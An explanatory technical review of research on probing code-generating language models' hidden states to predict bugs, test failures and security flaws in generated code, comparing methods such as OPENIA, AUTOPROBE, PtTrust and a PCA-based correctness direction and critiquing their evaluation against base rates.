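# Probing code-generating models' activations for bugs in their own code

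## What a probe reads and how generated code is labelled

A code-generating language model is a neural network that writes code in response to a request in ordinary language or a half-finished file. As it writes, it computes long vectors of numbers that the user never sees. A probe is a small classifier that takes such a vector as input and predicts some property of the text, such as a word's part of speech or whether a program has a bug. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups trained probes to predict bugs. Probes are attractive because the model already computes the vectors as it writes, whereas somebody has to write tests and a machine has to run them. If a probe could pick out the faulty programs, a developer could use it to decide which ones to test first.

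The idea of probing for bugs in code came from research on truthfulness. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) and Marks and Tegmark (2024) reported that a model's internal vectors differ between true and false statements. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) cite such findings as the inspiration for *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, and note that code is easier to grade than statements because it can be run against tests.

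### From tokens to hidden states

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words: `for`, `balance`, a bracket. Given the request and everything written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. (Diffusion language models, which repeatedly revise a partly masked text, are an exception. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, probed six of them.)

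Between the input and those probabilities lies a stack of layers, 32 of them in DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, an open model that several of the studies use. At each token position *t* the model starts from a vector *h*(0, *t*) that stands for the token itself. Each layer *ℓ* then computes a new vector from the one below it:

*h*(*ℓ*, *t*) = *f*ℓ( *h*(*ℓ*−1, *t*), context )

The context is what the layer gathers from earlier positions in the text. The vector *h*(*ℓ*, *t*) is the hidden state of token *t* at layer *ℓ*; many authors call it an activation or an internal representation. In Code Llama it has 4,096 coordinates. After the last layer *L*, one more step turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token:

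P(next token) = softmax( *W* · *h*(*L*, *t*) + *c* )

*W* and *c* are weights the model learned in training, and softmax rescales a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer reads the vector at a token position and adds an update to it, leaving the rest in place. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

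A 32-layer model produces 3,200 hidden states for a function of 100 tokens, and most probes use only one of them. A common choice is a state at the last token of the code, because the model has processed the whole program only at that point. A state from the first line cannot reflect a mistake in the tenth unless the mistake was already predictable. The main alternative is to average the states over all the tokens.

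### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the tool for image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points of a network, which take a measurement and leave the network as it was. For a yes-or-no property their classifier reduces to logistic regression:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

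Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of weights with one entry per coordinate, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each coordinate by its weight, adds the products and *b*, and converts the sum into a number *p* between 0 and 1. A sum of 2 gives *p* = 0.88, and a sum of −1 gives 0.27. For a hidden state with 2,048 coordinates, the probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers, compared with billions in the model.

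Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, show the usual procedure. They had two open models write ten solutions to each programming problem and ran the benchmark's tests on every solution. For each one they recorded a hidden state, and they then fitted a logistic regression on 512 examples per class. Fitting means adjusting *w* and *b* until *p* comes out high for programs that passed (*y* = 1) and low for programs that failed (*y* = 0). In formula, it minimises the sum over all examples of

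−[ *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*) ]

The model's own weights stay frozen while the probe is trained. Alain and Bengio note that fitting the probe is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally optimal.

### Three sources of labels

A probe can only learn the property its labels record. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (Vu, Bui and colleagues, 2025) defines separate labels for whether the code compiles, whether it does its job and whether it is secure.

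The compile label takes the least work to produce. For Python, Vu and colleagues count a solution as correct if the interpreter executes it successfully. This catches broken syntax but misses nearly everything a programmer would call a bug. In their data, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B wrote 1,640 solutions to the 164 short Python problems in HumanEval. Of these, 1,577 executed successfully and 1,294 passed their tests, so 283 programs are correct under the compile label but incorrect under the test label.

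Most of the studies label a program correct if it passes every test in the benchmark's suite and incorrect otherwise, so a program that fails on one rare input gets the same label as one that never works.

Passing the tests is a proxy for correctness, since a faulty program can pass and a correct one can fail. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for the sum of the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, counting positions from zero. A model's program went through the odd positions instead. On the list [3, 5] it returns 5 instead of 3, but on [3, 3] it returns 3, which is correct. The program would therefore pass a test suite made up only of lists like the second, and be labelled correct.

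Larger programs give incorrect code more ways to pass the tests. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects, graded with tests that the projects' developers wrote. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that some of those tests never run the code that a patch affects, and others run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) also reports incorrect patches that pass all the developers' tests.

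Tests also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 problems from a 500-problem version of the benchmark that engineers had already screened. Reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or task description of 59.4% of them. One test suite imports a function named `get_annotation`, a name missing from the task description, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. OpenAI chose the 138 because its o3 model did not solve them consistently, so the percentage does not apply to the whole set, but the roughly 82 flawed problems still make up 16% of the 500. OpenAI first recommended the harder SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the advice, reporting in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, some with tests that check so little that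 incomplete fixes pass.

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) used labels from these two benchmarks to probe models that edit real repositories over many steps. A probe trained on such labels learns to predict whether code passes one particular test suite. When the probe and the label disagree, the label may be wrong.

Security labels come from two main sources. Vu and colleagues ran two static analysers, Bandit and CodeQL, which search code for known dangerous patterns without running it. They counted a program as secure if it passed every check. Such tools miss flaws that match none of their patterns and raise many false alarms. An empty function would also pass. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) rules out empty functions with a joint label, which requires a program to be both functional and secure.

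Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, labelled functions using security fixes. The version before a fix counts as vulnerable, and the version after it counts as secure. Each pair carries a type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of software flaws such as SQL injection. Because these labels depend on somebody having found the flaw, a function labelled secure may contain another that nobody has reported.

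### Measuring a probe with AUC

The most common measure of a probe's performance is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe scores three passing programs 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failing programs 0.6 and 0.2. These form six pairs of one passing and one failing program. The passing program scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

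A probe with an AUC of 0.83 can still lead to poor decisions, because AUC measures how well the probe ranks programs and doesn't set a threshold for accepting them. In the example, accepting every program that scored above 0.5 would mean accepting the failing one at 0.6 and rejecting the passing one at 0.4, so three of the five decisions would be right.

AUC is more informative than plain accuracy when one class dominates. In Silva and colleagues' runs on SWE-bench Verified, more than 92% of the labels were positive, meaning that the current program parses. A classifier that always predicted "parses" would be over 92% accurate but have an AUC of 0.5. The trained probes' AUC stayed below 0.60. On SWE-Bench Pro, where between 52% and 57% of the labels were positive, it reached 0.78.

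AUC figures are hard to compare across studies for two reasons. First, most authors pool programs from many tasks, so a probe can score well by telling easy tasks from hard ones. Campos and colleagues therefore also report a within-task comparison, an AUC computed only over pairs of programs for the same task. Second, some authors use other measures. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the correct program gets the top score among four candidates. Guessing yields 25% on that measure, so a result of 50% is well above chance, whereas an AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

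### Safeguards against flattering results

A probe reads thousands of coordinates, often from only a few hundred tasks, so it can score well without detecting bugs. Solutions to the same task resemble each other. If seven of ten solutions are in the training data and three are in the test data, the probe can identify the task and predict whichever label was common among the seven. Campos and colleagues therefore assign 60% of tasks to training, 20% to validation and 20% to testing, keeping all solutions to a task in the same set. Wiryadi keeps whole repositories together for the same reason.

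The layer must be chosen with the same care. A 32-layer model offers 32 possible probes at every token position. If a researcher tried them all on the test programs and reported the best score, that score would partly reflect luck. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues choose the layer using validation tasks, then score it on separate test tasks. They also report the result for the layer that did best on the test tasks, but only as an upper bound.

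Another check is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels. When Silva and colleagues did this, the AUC fell to 0.50, compared with up to 0.83 for the real test labels. They conclude that the signal lies in the hidden states rather than in the probe's capacity to fit data. This is a little generous, because when the test set contains only new tasks, a probe of any size trained on random labels should fall to 0.50. The check would expose a leak between training and test data, but it cannot show that the probe responds to bugs rather than to something correlated with them, such as program length.

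Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a stricter version for grammar. They gave each word in the vocabulary the same random label everywhere it occurred, so memorising the training words did help on the test sentences. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, while a small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two did about equally well on the real task, but the network could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising, which is one reason to prefer linear probes. The design depends on words recurring, so it has no obvious counterpart for whole programs, which hardly ever recur.

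All of these checks use a single dataset. An out-of-distribution test is needed to check whether a probe also works on a benchmark, programming language or type of bug that was absent from its training.

### What can be decoded and what the model uses

Even a probe that passes every check shows only that the information can be extracted. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this limit to training the probe after the model and for a different purpose, so nothing ties the probe's success to how the model produces its output. It cites experiments in which probes recovered a property that was useless for the task the model had learned. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) applies the point to code, noting that an external classifier may read an answer from a hidden state even when the model's remaining layers cannot decode it. A high AUC for predicting that a program will fail therefore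 does not establish that the model used that information to choose the next token. Testing for use requires intervening on the hidden state and checking whether the output changes.

### Whose hidden states, and when

Studies of "internal signals of correctness" record a model's hidden states at different points. In *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) record them while the model generates a program, for instance at the final token of the code. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) records them at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code, so the probe's prediction is based only on the task.

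Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues put the task and a finished program into a prompt, run the model over it once without generating any text, and take the hidden state at the last token. The model need not have written the program, and in their pairs the correct program can be the benchmark's reference solution. The model also doesn't have to assess the code in words, as it would if asked to review it.

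Probing a model as it writes a program differs little from probing it as it re-reads that program. A hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the same prompt and program produce the same states in both cases. Re-reading changes the text around the program, for example by adding a question about correctness after the code. Campos and colleagues compared the two on identical programs. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the probe reached an AUC of 0.895 at the last token of the code as the model wrote it and 0.886 when the model judged the finished program. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 0.864 and 0.851. Both gaps are within the variation between repeat runs, which differed by up to 0.02.

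Wiryadi probes a different model from the one that wrote the code. The most widely used coding agents run on models whose weights are not public, so customers cannot record their hidden states. But customers can pass the agent's code to an open model and probe that model as it processes the code. A signal found this way is evidence about the code and the open model, not about what the agent's hidden states contained when it wrote the bug.

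## Classifiers trained on the states recorded while the model writes

### OPENIA: one hidden state per program

Bui and colleagues trained a probe called OPENIA to predict whether a program would pass its tests. They used five open code models: DeepSeek Coder with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, Code Llama with 7 and 13 billion, and Magicoder with 7 billion. Each model wrote ten solutions to every task in HumanEval, MBPP (500 more short Python problems) and DevEval (1,825 tasks that involve writing a function for an existing software project). They labeled each solution by running the benchmark's tests on it.

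A small neural network classifies each solution from the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the response. That token often comes after the code, because the models tend to follow a function with a sentence or two of explanation. The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units. For a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, it has about 530,000 parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. The network trains in about a minute and takes 0.6 milliseconds to score a program.

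The table gives OPENIA's accuracy in three tests. In the first, the probe was trained on MBPP and judged HumanEval solutions. In the second, it was trained on 90% of the tasks in a benchmark and judged solutions to the other 10%. The third used DevEval. The "constant answer" columns give the accuracy of a classifier that always picks the more common label, calculated from the numbers of passing and failing solutions in the whole benchmark.

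| Model | MBPP to HumanEval | Constant answer | New tasks, same benchmark | DevEval | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Code Llama 7B | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Code Llama 13B | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Magicoder 7B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

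Across benchmarks, OPENIA's probe beat giving every program the same label by 13 points for the smallest model and by 8 and 5 points for the two Code Llamas. But for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and Magicoder, it was 14 and 17 points less accurate than calling every program correct.

Bui and colleagues attribute the drop between MBPP and HumanEval to differences in how the prompts are worded. When they trained on a mixture of prompts, accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.72. The pass rate may matter too. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B solved 63% of its MBPP attempts but 79% of its HumanEval attempts, so a probe fitted to the lower rate could reject too many programs even if it ranked them well. An AUC would distinguish a poor ranking from a badly placed threshold, but they used accuracy, precision, recall and F1.

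OPENIA did clearly better within a benchmark. Over HumanEval and MBPP together, its accuracy was 10 to 20 points higher than that of a constant answer, which would score between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model. More data of the same kind would probably add little. For DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, accuracy rose from 0.71 with a fifth of the training data to 0.77 with three fifths, then levelled off.

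A classifier could also learn to spot bad code from the text alone. To test this, Bui and colleagues fed the finished programs to CodeBERT and CodeT5+, two small models that convert code into vectors, and trained the same kind of network on those vectors. On new tasks from the same benchmark, OPENIA was between 1 and 11 points more accurate than the better of the two. The hidden states of the model that wrote the code therefore contain useful information that the encoders' vectors lack, though the advantage almost disappears for Magicoder.

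### Repository code and the base rate

OPENIA's highest accuracies are on DevEval, where most solutions fail. With DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, 13,009 of 17,330 solutions failed their tests, so a classifier that always answered "incorrect" would have an accuracy of 0.75, the same as OPENIA. For the other four models, OPENIA's accuracy ranges from 3 points below to 1 point above what always answering "incorrect" would score.

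The failure rate on DevEval's test portion could differ slightly from the rate on the whole benchmark. LLM-Check, a method in the same comparison that uses the model's internal signals without any training, scores 0.74 accuracy and 0.63 F1 for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B. Always answering "incorrect" would get the same scores if 74% of the test programs failed. If that is the failure rate, OPENIA beats that baseline by one point.

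OPENIA does show a gain on the weighted F1 score. F1 combines precision (of the programs that the probe calls incorrect, how many really are) and recall (of the programs that really are incorrect, how many the probe finds):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, weighted by how common each label is. When three quarters of the programs fail, a classifier that always predicts "incorrect" has an F1 of 0.86 on failing programs and 0 on passing ones, so its weighted F1 is 0.75 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.64, compared with 0.73 for OPENIA.

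For example, suppose 75 of 100 programs fail and 25 pass, and a probe accepts 8 of the passing programs and 8 of the failing ones. Its accuracy is (67 + 8)/100 = 0.75, the same as always predicting failure. Its weighted F1 is 0.73 and its weighted precision 0.72, both within a point of OPENIA's reported scores. Half of the 16 accepted programs pass, compared with a fifth of the 84 rejected ones, so the probe carries information about which programs work, although it misses 17 of the 25 that do.

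Bui and colleagues chose weighted measures to deal with the imbalance between passing and failing programs. But recall weighted by how common each label is equals accuracy, so the accuracy and recall columns in their results are identical. Weighting both labels equally would have exposed a classifier that always gives the same answer, because it would score 0.5.

Their headline claim is a threefold improvement on repository code over the F1 of a model that they asked to judge its own programs. A later section examines this comparison.

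### Which programs OPENIA misjudges

Bui and colleagues also broke down their results by error type for 1,640 solutions, apparently Code Llama 7B's answers to HumanEval. Of the 996 failing programs, 825 ran but returned a wrong result. The F1 for all failing programs was 0.82. It was highest for programs that timed out (0.89) and lowest for those that read past the end of a list (0.73). They suggest that index errors are harder to detect because they depend on the input at run time, whereas an undefined variable is visible in the code itself.

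The sample is too small to support that. Precision is 1 in a group containing only failing programs, so F1 depends on recall alone, and an F1 of 0.73 corresponds to finding 11 of the 19 index errors. At its recall of about 69% for all failing programs, OPENIA would have found 13. The same conversion gives a recall of 60% for passing programs, so OPENIA wrongly rejected about two in five.

OPENIA's F1 was 0.81 for programs of up to 30 tokens, fell to 0.66 for those of 51 to 70 tokens, and rose again for longer ones. F1 also varied with task difficulty, as rated by the code models themselves. It was 0.75 on easy tasks, about 0.60 on medium ones and higher again on hard ones. Bui and colleagues suggest that the model's confidence is more distinct at the extremes. A simpler explanation is that a model passes most easy tasks and fails most hard ones, so a probe that only estimated difficulty would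 do well on both and badly on medium tasks.

Problem difficulty may also explain the results across programming languages. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B wrote solutions to HumanEval problems in eight languages, and the probe was trained on seven of them and tested on the eighth. F1 averaged 0.75, with 0.88 for TypeScript and 0.67 for Python. But HumanEval has the same problems in every language, so the training data included solutions to the test problems in other languages. The probe could have learned which problems the model usually fails, whatever the language.

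### The best layer and token differ by model

OPENIA uses the last layer because it is closest to the model's output. When Bui and colleagues tried other layers on short problems, the best was layer 28 of 32 for Magicoder, layer 20 for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and layer 16 for Code Llama 7B. On repository code, the last layer was best for Code Llama. The researchers reason that early layers mostly represent individual tokens and their neighbours, while the final layers specialise in producing the next token.

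For Magicoder, however, the last token's state after a single layer gives a surprisingly high F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.74 to 0.78 at the last layer. One layer can do little more than identify which tokens occurred earlier in the text, so much of the score may come from surface features of the response, such as its vocabulary or how it ends.

Vu and colleagues, a team that overlaps with OPENIA's, compared layers and tokens for probes trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval. The last token of the response worked best for DeepSeek Coder and Magicoder, and the last token of the code worked best for Code Llama. The first token of the response worked poorly for DeepSeek Coder and Code Llama but fairly well for Magicoder. The choice of layer hardly mattered for DeepSeek Coder, but for Magicoder the F1 of probes on the last token rose by 40% from the first layer to the last.

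Some of this variation may be noise. In that comparison, a probe on Magicoder's last token at the last layer gets an F1 of 0.69. In the same paper's main results, OPENIA uses the same state, trains and tests on the same benchmarks, and gets 0.58. If what appears to be the same probe can differ by 11 points between runs, a gap of a few points between neighbouring layers means little. Studies that use a correctness direction instead of a trained classifier must also choose which token and layer to read.

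### AUTOPROBE: learning which states to use

Vu and colleagues therefore built AUTOPROBE, a probe that learns which states to rely on. It uses the hidden states at four tokens: the first and last of the response, and the first and last of the code. Every response has these four tokens, so the input is the same size for short and long programs. At each token, AUTOPROBE takes the hidden state from every *k*-th layer. With *k* = 4 and a 32-layer model, that makes 8 layers and 32 hidden states per program.

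The probe then gives each state *h*ᵢ a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

*e*ᵢ = *w* · *h*ᵢ + *b*

*α*ᵢ = exp(*e*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*e*ⱼ)

If three states score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. AUTOPROBE multiplies each state by its weight and merges the results into one vector, for instance by adding them or by keeping the largest value in each coordinate. It feeds that vector to the same kind of network that OPENIA uses. The scoring weights *w* are trained together with the network, on the same pass or fail labels, so a state gets a high weight if relying on it reduces the prediction error. Because the score depends on the state, the weights can differ between programs.

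One MBPP task, for example, asks for a function that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares. Code Llama, DeepSeek Coder and Magicoder all wrote nearly the same function, which checks for a sum of two squares instead. It returns False for 15, although 15 = 4² − 1². OPENIA classified Code Llama's version as incorrect but the other two as correct. It reads only the last token, and the responses ended differently. AUTOPROBE classified all three as incorrect.

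Vu and colleagues tested parts of the probe's design with CodeGemma 7B on MBPP. Giving all states equal weight lowered accuracy from 0.76 to 0.70. Replacing the final network with logistic regression left accuracy about the same (0.77). Reading every token instead of four lowered F1 to about 0.70 and used 18 times as much memory. The test set had only about 50 tasks, with ten solutions each. Solutions to the same task often pass or fail together, so three or four tasks could account for a six-point gap.

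### Compiling, passing tests and security

The table gives AUTOPROBE's main results for the compile, test and security labels, with accuracy averaged over six models, the five from OPENIA plus CodeGemma 7B. The accuracy of the constant answer again comes from the counts of each label, and CodeT5+ takes only the finished code as input.

| Property and benchmark | Constant answer | CodeT5+ | OPENIA | AUTOPROBE |
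|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles, HumanEval | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Compiles, DevEval | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Passes tests, HumanEval | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Passes tests, DevEval | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Secure, four benchmarks | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

High accuracies on HumanEval are weak evidence that a classifier can predict whether code compiles, because nearly all the programs do. AUTOPROBE scores 0.96 for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, but 96% of that model's solutions compile, so always predicting success would score about the same. DevEval is a better test because its labels are more balanced. AUTOPROBE scores 0.64 there for the same model, compared with 0.53 for always giving the same answer.

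When predicting whether code passes its tests, AUTOPROBE is on average 4 points more accurate than OPENIA on HumanEval and 1 point more accurate on DevEval. On DevEval, neither probe does better than always giving the same answer. On HumanEval, AUTOPROBE does worse than that constant answer for two models, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and Magicoder.

Vu and colleagues state their gains as percentages of the other method's score. Their largest gain over OPENIA is the 18% for security, and the largest difference in accuracy is 13 points (0.88 for AUTOPROBE and 0.75 for OPENIA, with Code Llama 13B). The 19% for compiling and 111% for passing tests match AUTOPROBE's average lead on DevEval over the code models' own verdicts, not over OPENIA. Those verdicts were often little better than calling everything correct.

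The probes beat the constant answer most clearly on security, by 17 to 35 points in AUTOPROBE's case. CodeT5+ also does best on security, where it slightly outperforms OPENIA. This is partly because the labels come from pattern-matching tools, so any classifier that learns the same patterns will agree with them. AUTOPROBE's 6-point lead over CodeT5+ is therefore a fairer estimate of what the hidden states add than its lead over the constant answer.

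A trained AUTOPROBE transfers poorly to other models, although Vu and colleagues describe the method as "model-agnostic". When they trained it on two models and tested it on a third, F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.52 on Code Llama and by 7 to 10 points on DeepSeek Coder and Magicoder. All three models have 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates, so the vectors fit the probe, but the same coordinate need not represent the same thing in two models. Anyone who switches models therefore has to collect new states and labels and train the probe again.

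### PtTrust: training on unlabelled code first

OPENIA and AUTOPROBE assess a program as a whole, so the developer still has to find the bug. *Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States* (Huang and Nishikino, 2025) presents PtTrust, a system that ranks the lines of a faulty program by how likely they are to contain the mistake. Labels for single lines are hard to obtain, so PtTrust does most of its training before using any.

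In the first stage, the code model reads thousands of existing programs without writing anything. PtTrust records one hidden state per line, at the token that ends the line, which cuts the number of states from 9.9 million to 280,000. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that compresses each state *s* into a code *z* with only a few non-zero entries and reconstructs the state from it:

*z* = TopK( *W*ₑ · (*s* − *b*₁) + *b*₂ )

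*ŝ* = *W*_d · *z* + *b*₁

TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the others to zero. Training minimises the squared distance between *s* and *ŝ*, so the few remaining values have to capture the most important features of the state. For Code Llama 34B, this replaces 8,192 coordinates with a much shorter description.

A second term in the training objective pushes correct and incorrect lines apart by penalizing any matched pair whose codes are closer together than a distance *ε*. Some pairs come from collections of known bugs. Huang and Nishikino made the others by deleting a line or swapping two lines in a working program. They call this stage unsupervised, but the known bugs are a form of label.

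The second stage needs far less data. The model writes solutions to 368 Python tasks, and GPT-4o and the researchers mark the faulty lines. A small network then learns to rank lines from their codes *z*.

To measure what the first stage adds, Huang and Nishikino trained the same small network directly on the raw hidden states. They compared this plain probe with PtTrust on code editing, translation between Python and Java, and repairs to Java programs, using Code Llama 34B, StarCoder2 15B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. They scored each method by the share of all faulty tokens that fell in its top-ranked line. PtTrust beat the plain probe in all nine combinations of task and model, by 6 to 16 percentage points. On translation with StarCoder2, for example, PtTrust's top-ranked line contained 22% of the faulty tokens, compared with 5% for the plain probe.

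The advantage makes sense when labels are scarce, since a network with thousands of inputs and a few hundred examples will fit noise in the data. But the ranking is still unreliable. Even in the best case, the top-ranked line contained only 35% of the faulty tokens. A much simpler method, ranking lines by the model's uncertainty about their tokens, beat the plain probe in six of the nine combinations. It also beat PtTrust on repairs with Qwen2.5-Coder, where the second stage had only 60 faulty repairs to train on.

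PtTrust is weaker at judging whole programs, although it was the most accurate of three methods in seven of nine combinations of model and task. For editing and translation, the number of failures is known for each model, so PtTrust can be compared with always giving the more common answer. It is more accurate than that in three of the six cases, one of them by less than a percentage point. With Qwen2.5-Coder on editing, PtTrust's accuracy is 63%, while labeling every answer correct would give 69%.

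### Do the results hold for newer models?

OPENIA and AUTOPROBE use models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 13 billion parameters. PtTrust uses larger models, with up to 34 billion parameters, but none newer than 2024. By late 2026 all of them were small and old. Newer models make fewer simple mistakes, so a probe that worked by recognising simple mistakes might no longer help.

The closest replication of OPENIA is Klassert's (2026) master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*. Klassert also worked with Campos and Ulges on the study described in the previous section. The thesis covers four open models from the second half of 2025: Qwen3-Coder-30B, gpt-oss-20b, Nemotron 3 Nano and Olmo 3.1 32B. Each model wrote ten solutions to every task in two harder benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (competition problems) and BigCodeBench (practical tasks that require calls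 to Python libraries).

On LiveCodeBench, the best single hidden state gave an AUC of 0.90 for Qwen3-Coder, 0.89 for Nemotron, 0.86 for gpt-oss and 0.85 for Olmo. On BigCodeBench, the AUCs were 0.68, 0.64, 0.65 and 0.73, in the same order. AUC doesn't depend on how many programs pass, so the base-rate problem doesn't affect these results. They show that the signal exists in newer models and that its strength depends heavily on the benchmark.

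The thesis also compares its F1 scores of up to 0.96 with OPENIA's 0.83, but this comparison is less informative. The 0.96 comes from Nemotron on LiveCodeBench, where 4,641 of the 5,304 programs in the data passed, so calling every program correct would give an F1 of 0.93. The data also exclude nearly half of Nemotron's responses, mostly because the model reached the 4,000-token limit before writing a program.

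Klassert's results suggest that a probe need not combine many tokens. Joining the states of two tokens was not consistently better than using one, and a network that read the states of all code tokens in order did worse than a single state in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. The state of the last token of the code, or of the response, usually worked as well as anything more elaborate. These results don't refute AUTOPROBE, which also combines layers, whereas Klassert used only the last layer. The type of classifier made little difference in Klassert's experiments, where decision trees and a small neural network had almost the same AUC.

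Klassert also tried to locate faulty lines. Another model repaired each failing program with as few changes as possible, and the lines it changed counted as faulty. In the best setting, the three top-ranked lines included a faulty one in 81% of programs already known to be wrong. The success rate of random guessing depends on the share of faulty lines, which was 42% in Qwen3-Coder's failing programs and 17% in gpt-oss's. If faulty lines were spread evenly across programs, three lines picked at random would include one about 80% of the time for Qwen3-Coder and 43% for gpt-oss.

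Other work on recent models probes the states earlier, at the last token of the prompt. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* does this with Qwen3-Coder-30B and two older models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Di Cicco did the same with Qwen3-4B on LiveCodeBench and reached an AUC of 0.88.

Klassert's data contain a similar result. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, a probe on the state at the first token of the response, before the model has written any code, has an AUC of 0.86, only 4 points lower than a probe on the state at the end of the code. LiveCodeBench mixes easy, medium and hard problems in roughly equal parts, so a probe can score well by recognising which problems are hard.

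## A correctness direction from pairs of right and wrong programs

If every comparison is between two programs for the same task, problem difficulty cannot explain the result. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues presented a method built on such pairs at ICSE, a software engineering conference, in April 2026. They adapted it from *Representation Engineering* (2023), in which Zou, Phan and colleagues used it to look for truthfulness, honesty and other concepts in the hidden states of language models.

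The method produces a correctness direction, a single vector with as many coordinates as a hidden state. A program's score is the position of its hidden state along that vector. Computing the direction requires a few dozen pairs of programs and takes a few seconds.

### From pairs to a direction

For each task *i*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues take one correct and one incorrect program. The prompt for each program also contains the task, but doesn't say whether the program is correct. The researchers subtract the hidden states at the last token:

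*d*ᵢ = *h*(correctᵢ) − *h*(incorrectᵢ)

The subtraction removes whatever the two states have in common. If a hidden state were the sum of a part that depends on the task and a part that depends on the program, the task part would cancel.

The next step is to centre the differences by subtracting their mean *d̄* from each one. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction in which the centred differences vary most, which is the vector *v* of length 1 that maximises

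Σᵢ ( *v* · (*d*ᵢ − *d̄*) )²

This vector is the first principal component. Its sign is arbitrary, because *v* and −*v* give the same sum. The researchers therefore use the labelled pairs to choose a sign *σ*, which is +1 if the correct programs mostly have high projections and −1 if they mostly have low ones.

They repeat all this for every layer and keep the one that does best on validation tasks. A new program *x* then gets the score

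*s*(*x*) = *σ* · ( *h*(*x*) · *v* )

The score has no threshold, so a developer can use it to rank several programs for a task but not to determine whether a single program is correct.

The prompt changes between fitting and testing. The test prompt contains an instruction to consider the amount of correctness in the code and ends with the unfinished sentence "The amount of correctness in the code is". The researchers read the hidden state at that point, without having the model complete the sentence.

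### Choosing one program out of four

To test the direction, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues built a multiple-choice task. Each question offers the benchmark's reference solution, which counts as correct, and three language-model attempts that failed the tests. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

For BigCodeBench, the failed attempts came from Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the researchers used the 457 tasks (out of 1,140) that all three failed. HumanEval is easier, so they took its failed attempts from three small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, which left 151 tasks. They fitted each direction on a tenth of the tasks, or about 46 pairs for BigCodeBench and 15 for HumanEval.

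They read hidden states from four other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Mistral, Qwen2.5-Coder, OpenCoder and Code Llama. The highest-scoring program was the correct one in 50% to 56% of BigCodeBench questions and 41% to 61% of HumanEval questions, depending on the model. Choosing programs by the same models' log-likelihood or stated confidence gave worse results on both benchmarks. A later section compares these methods.

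Directions fitted on other data did worse on BigCodeBench. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 48% with pairs from MBPP+, a set of beginner-level Python problems, and from 12% to 33% with a handful of tasks that a language model had made up. Qwen's 12% is odd, since a direction unrelated to the right answer would score about 25%. Qwen's direction must have ranked the reference solutions low fairly consistently.

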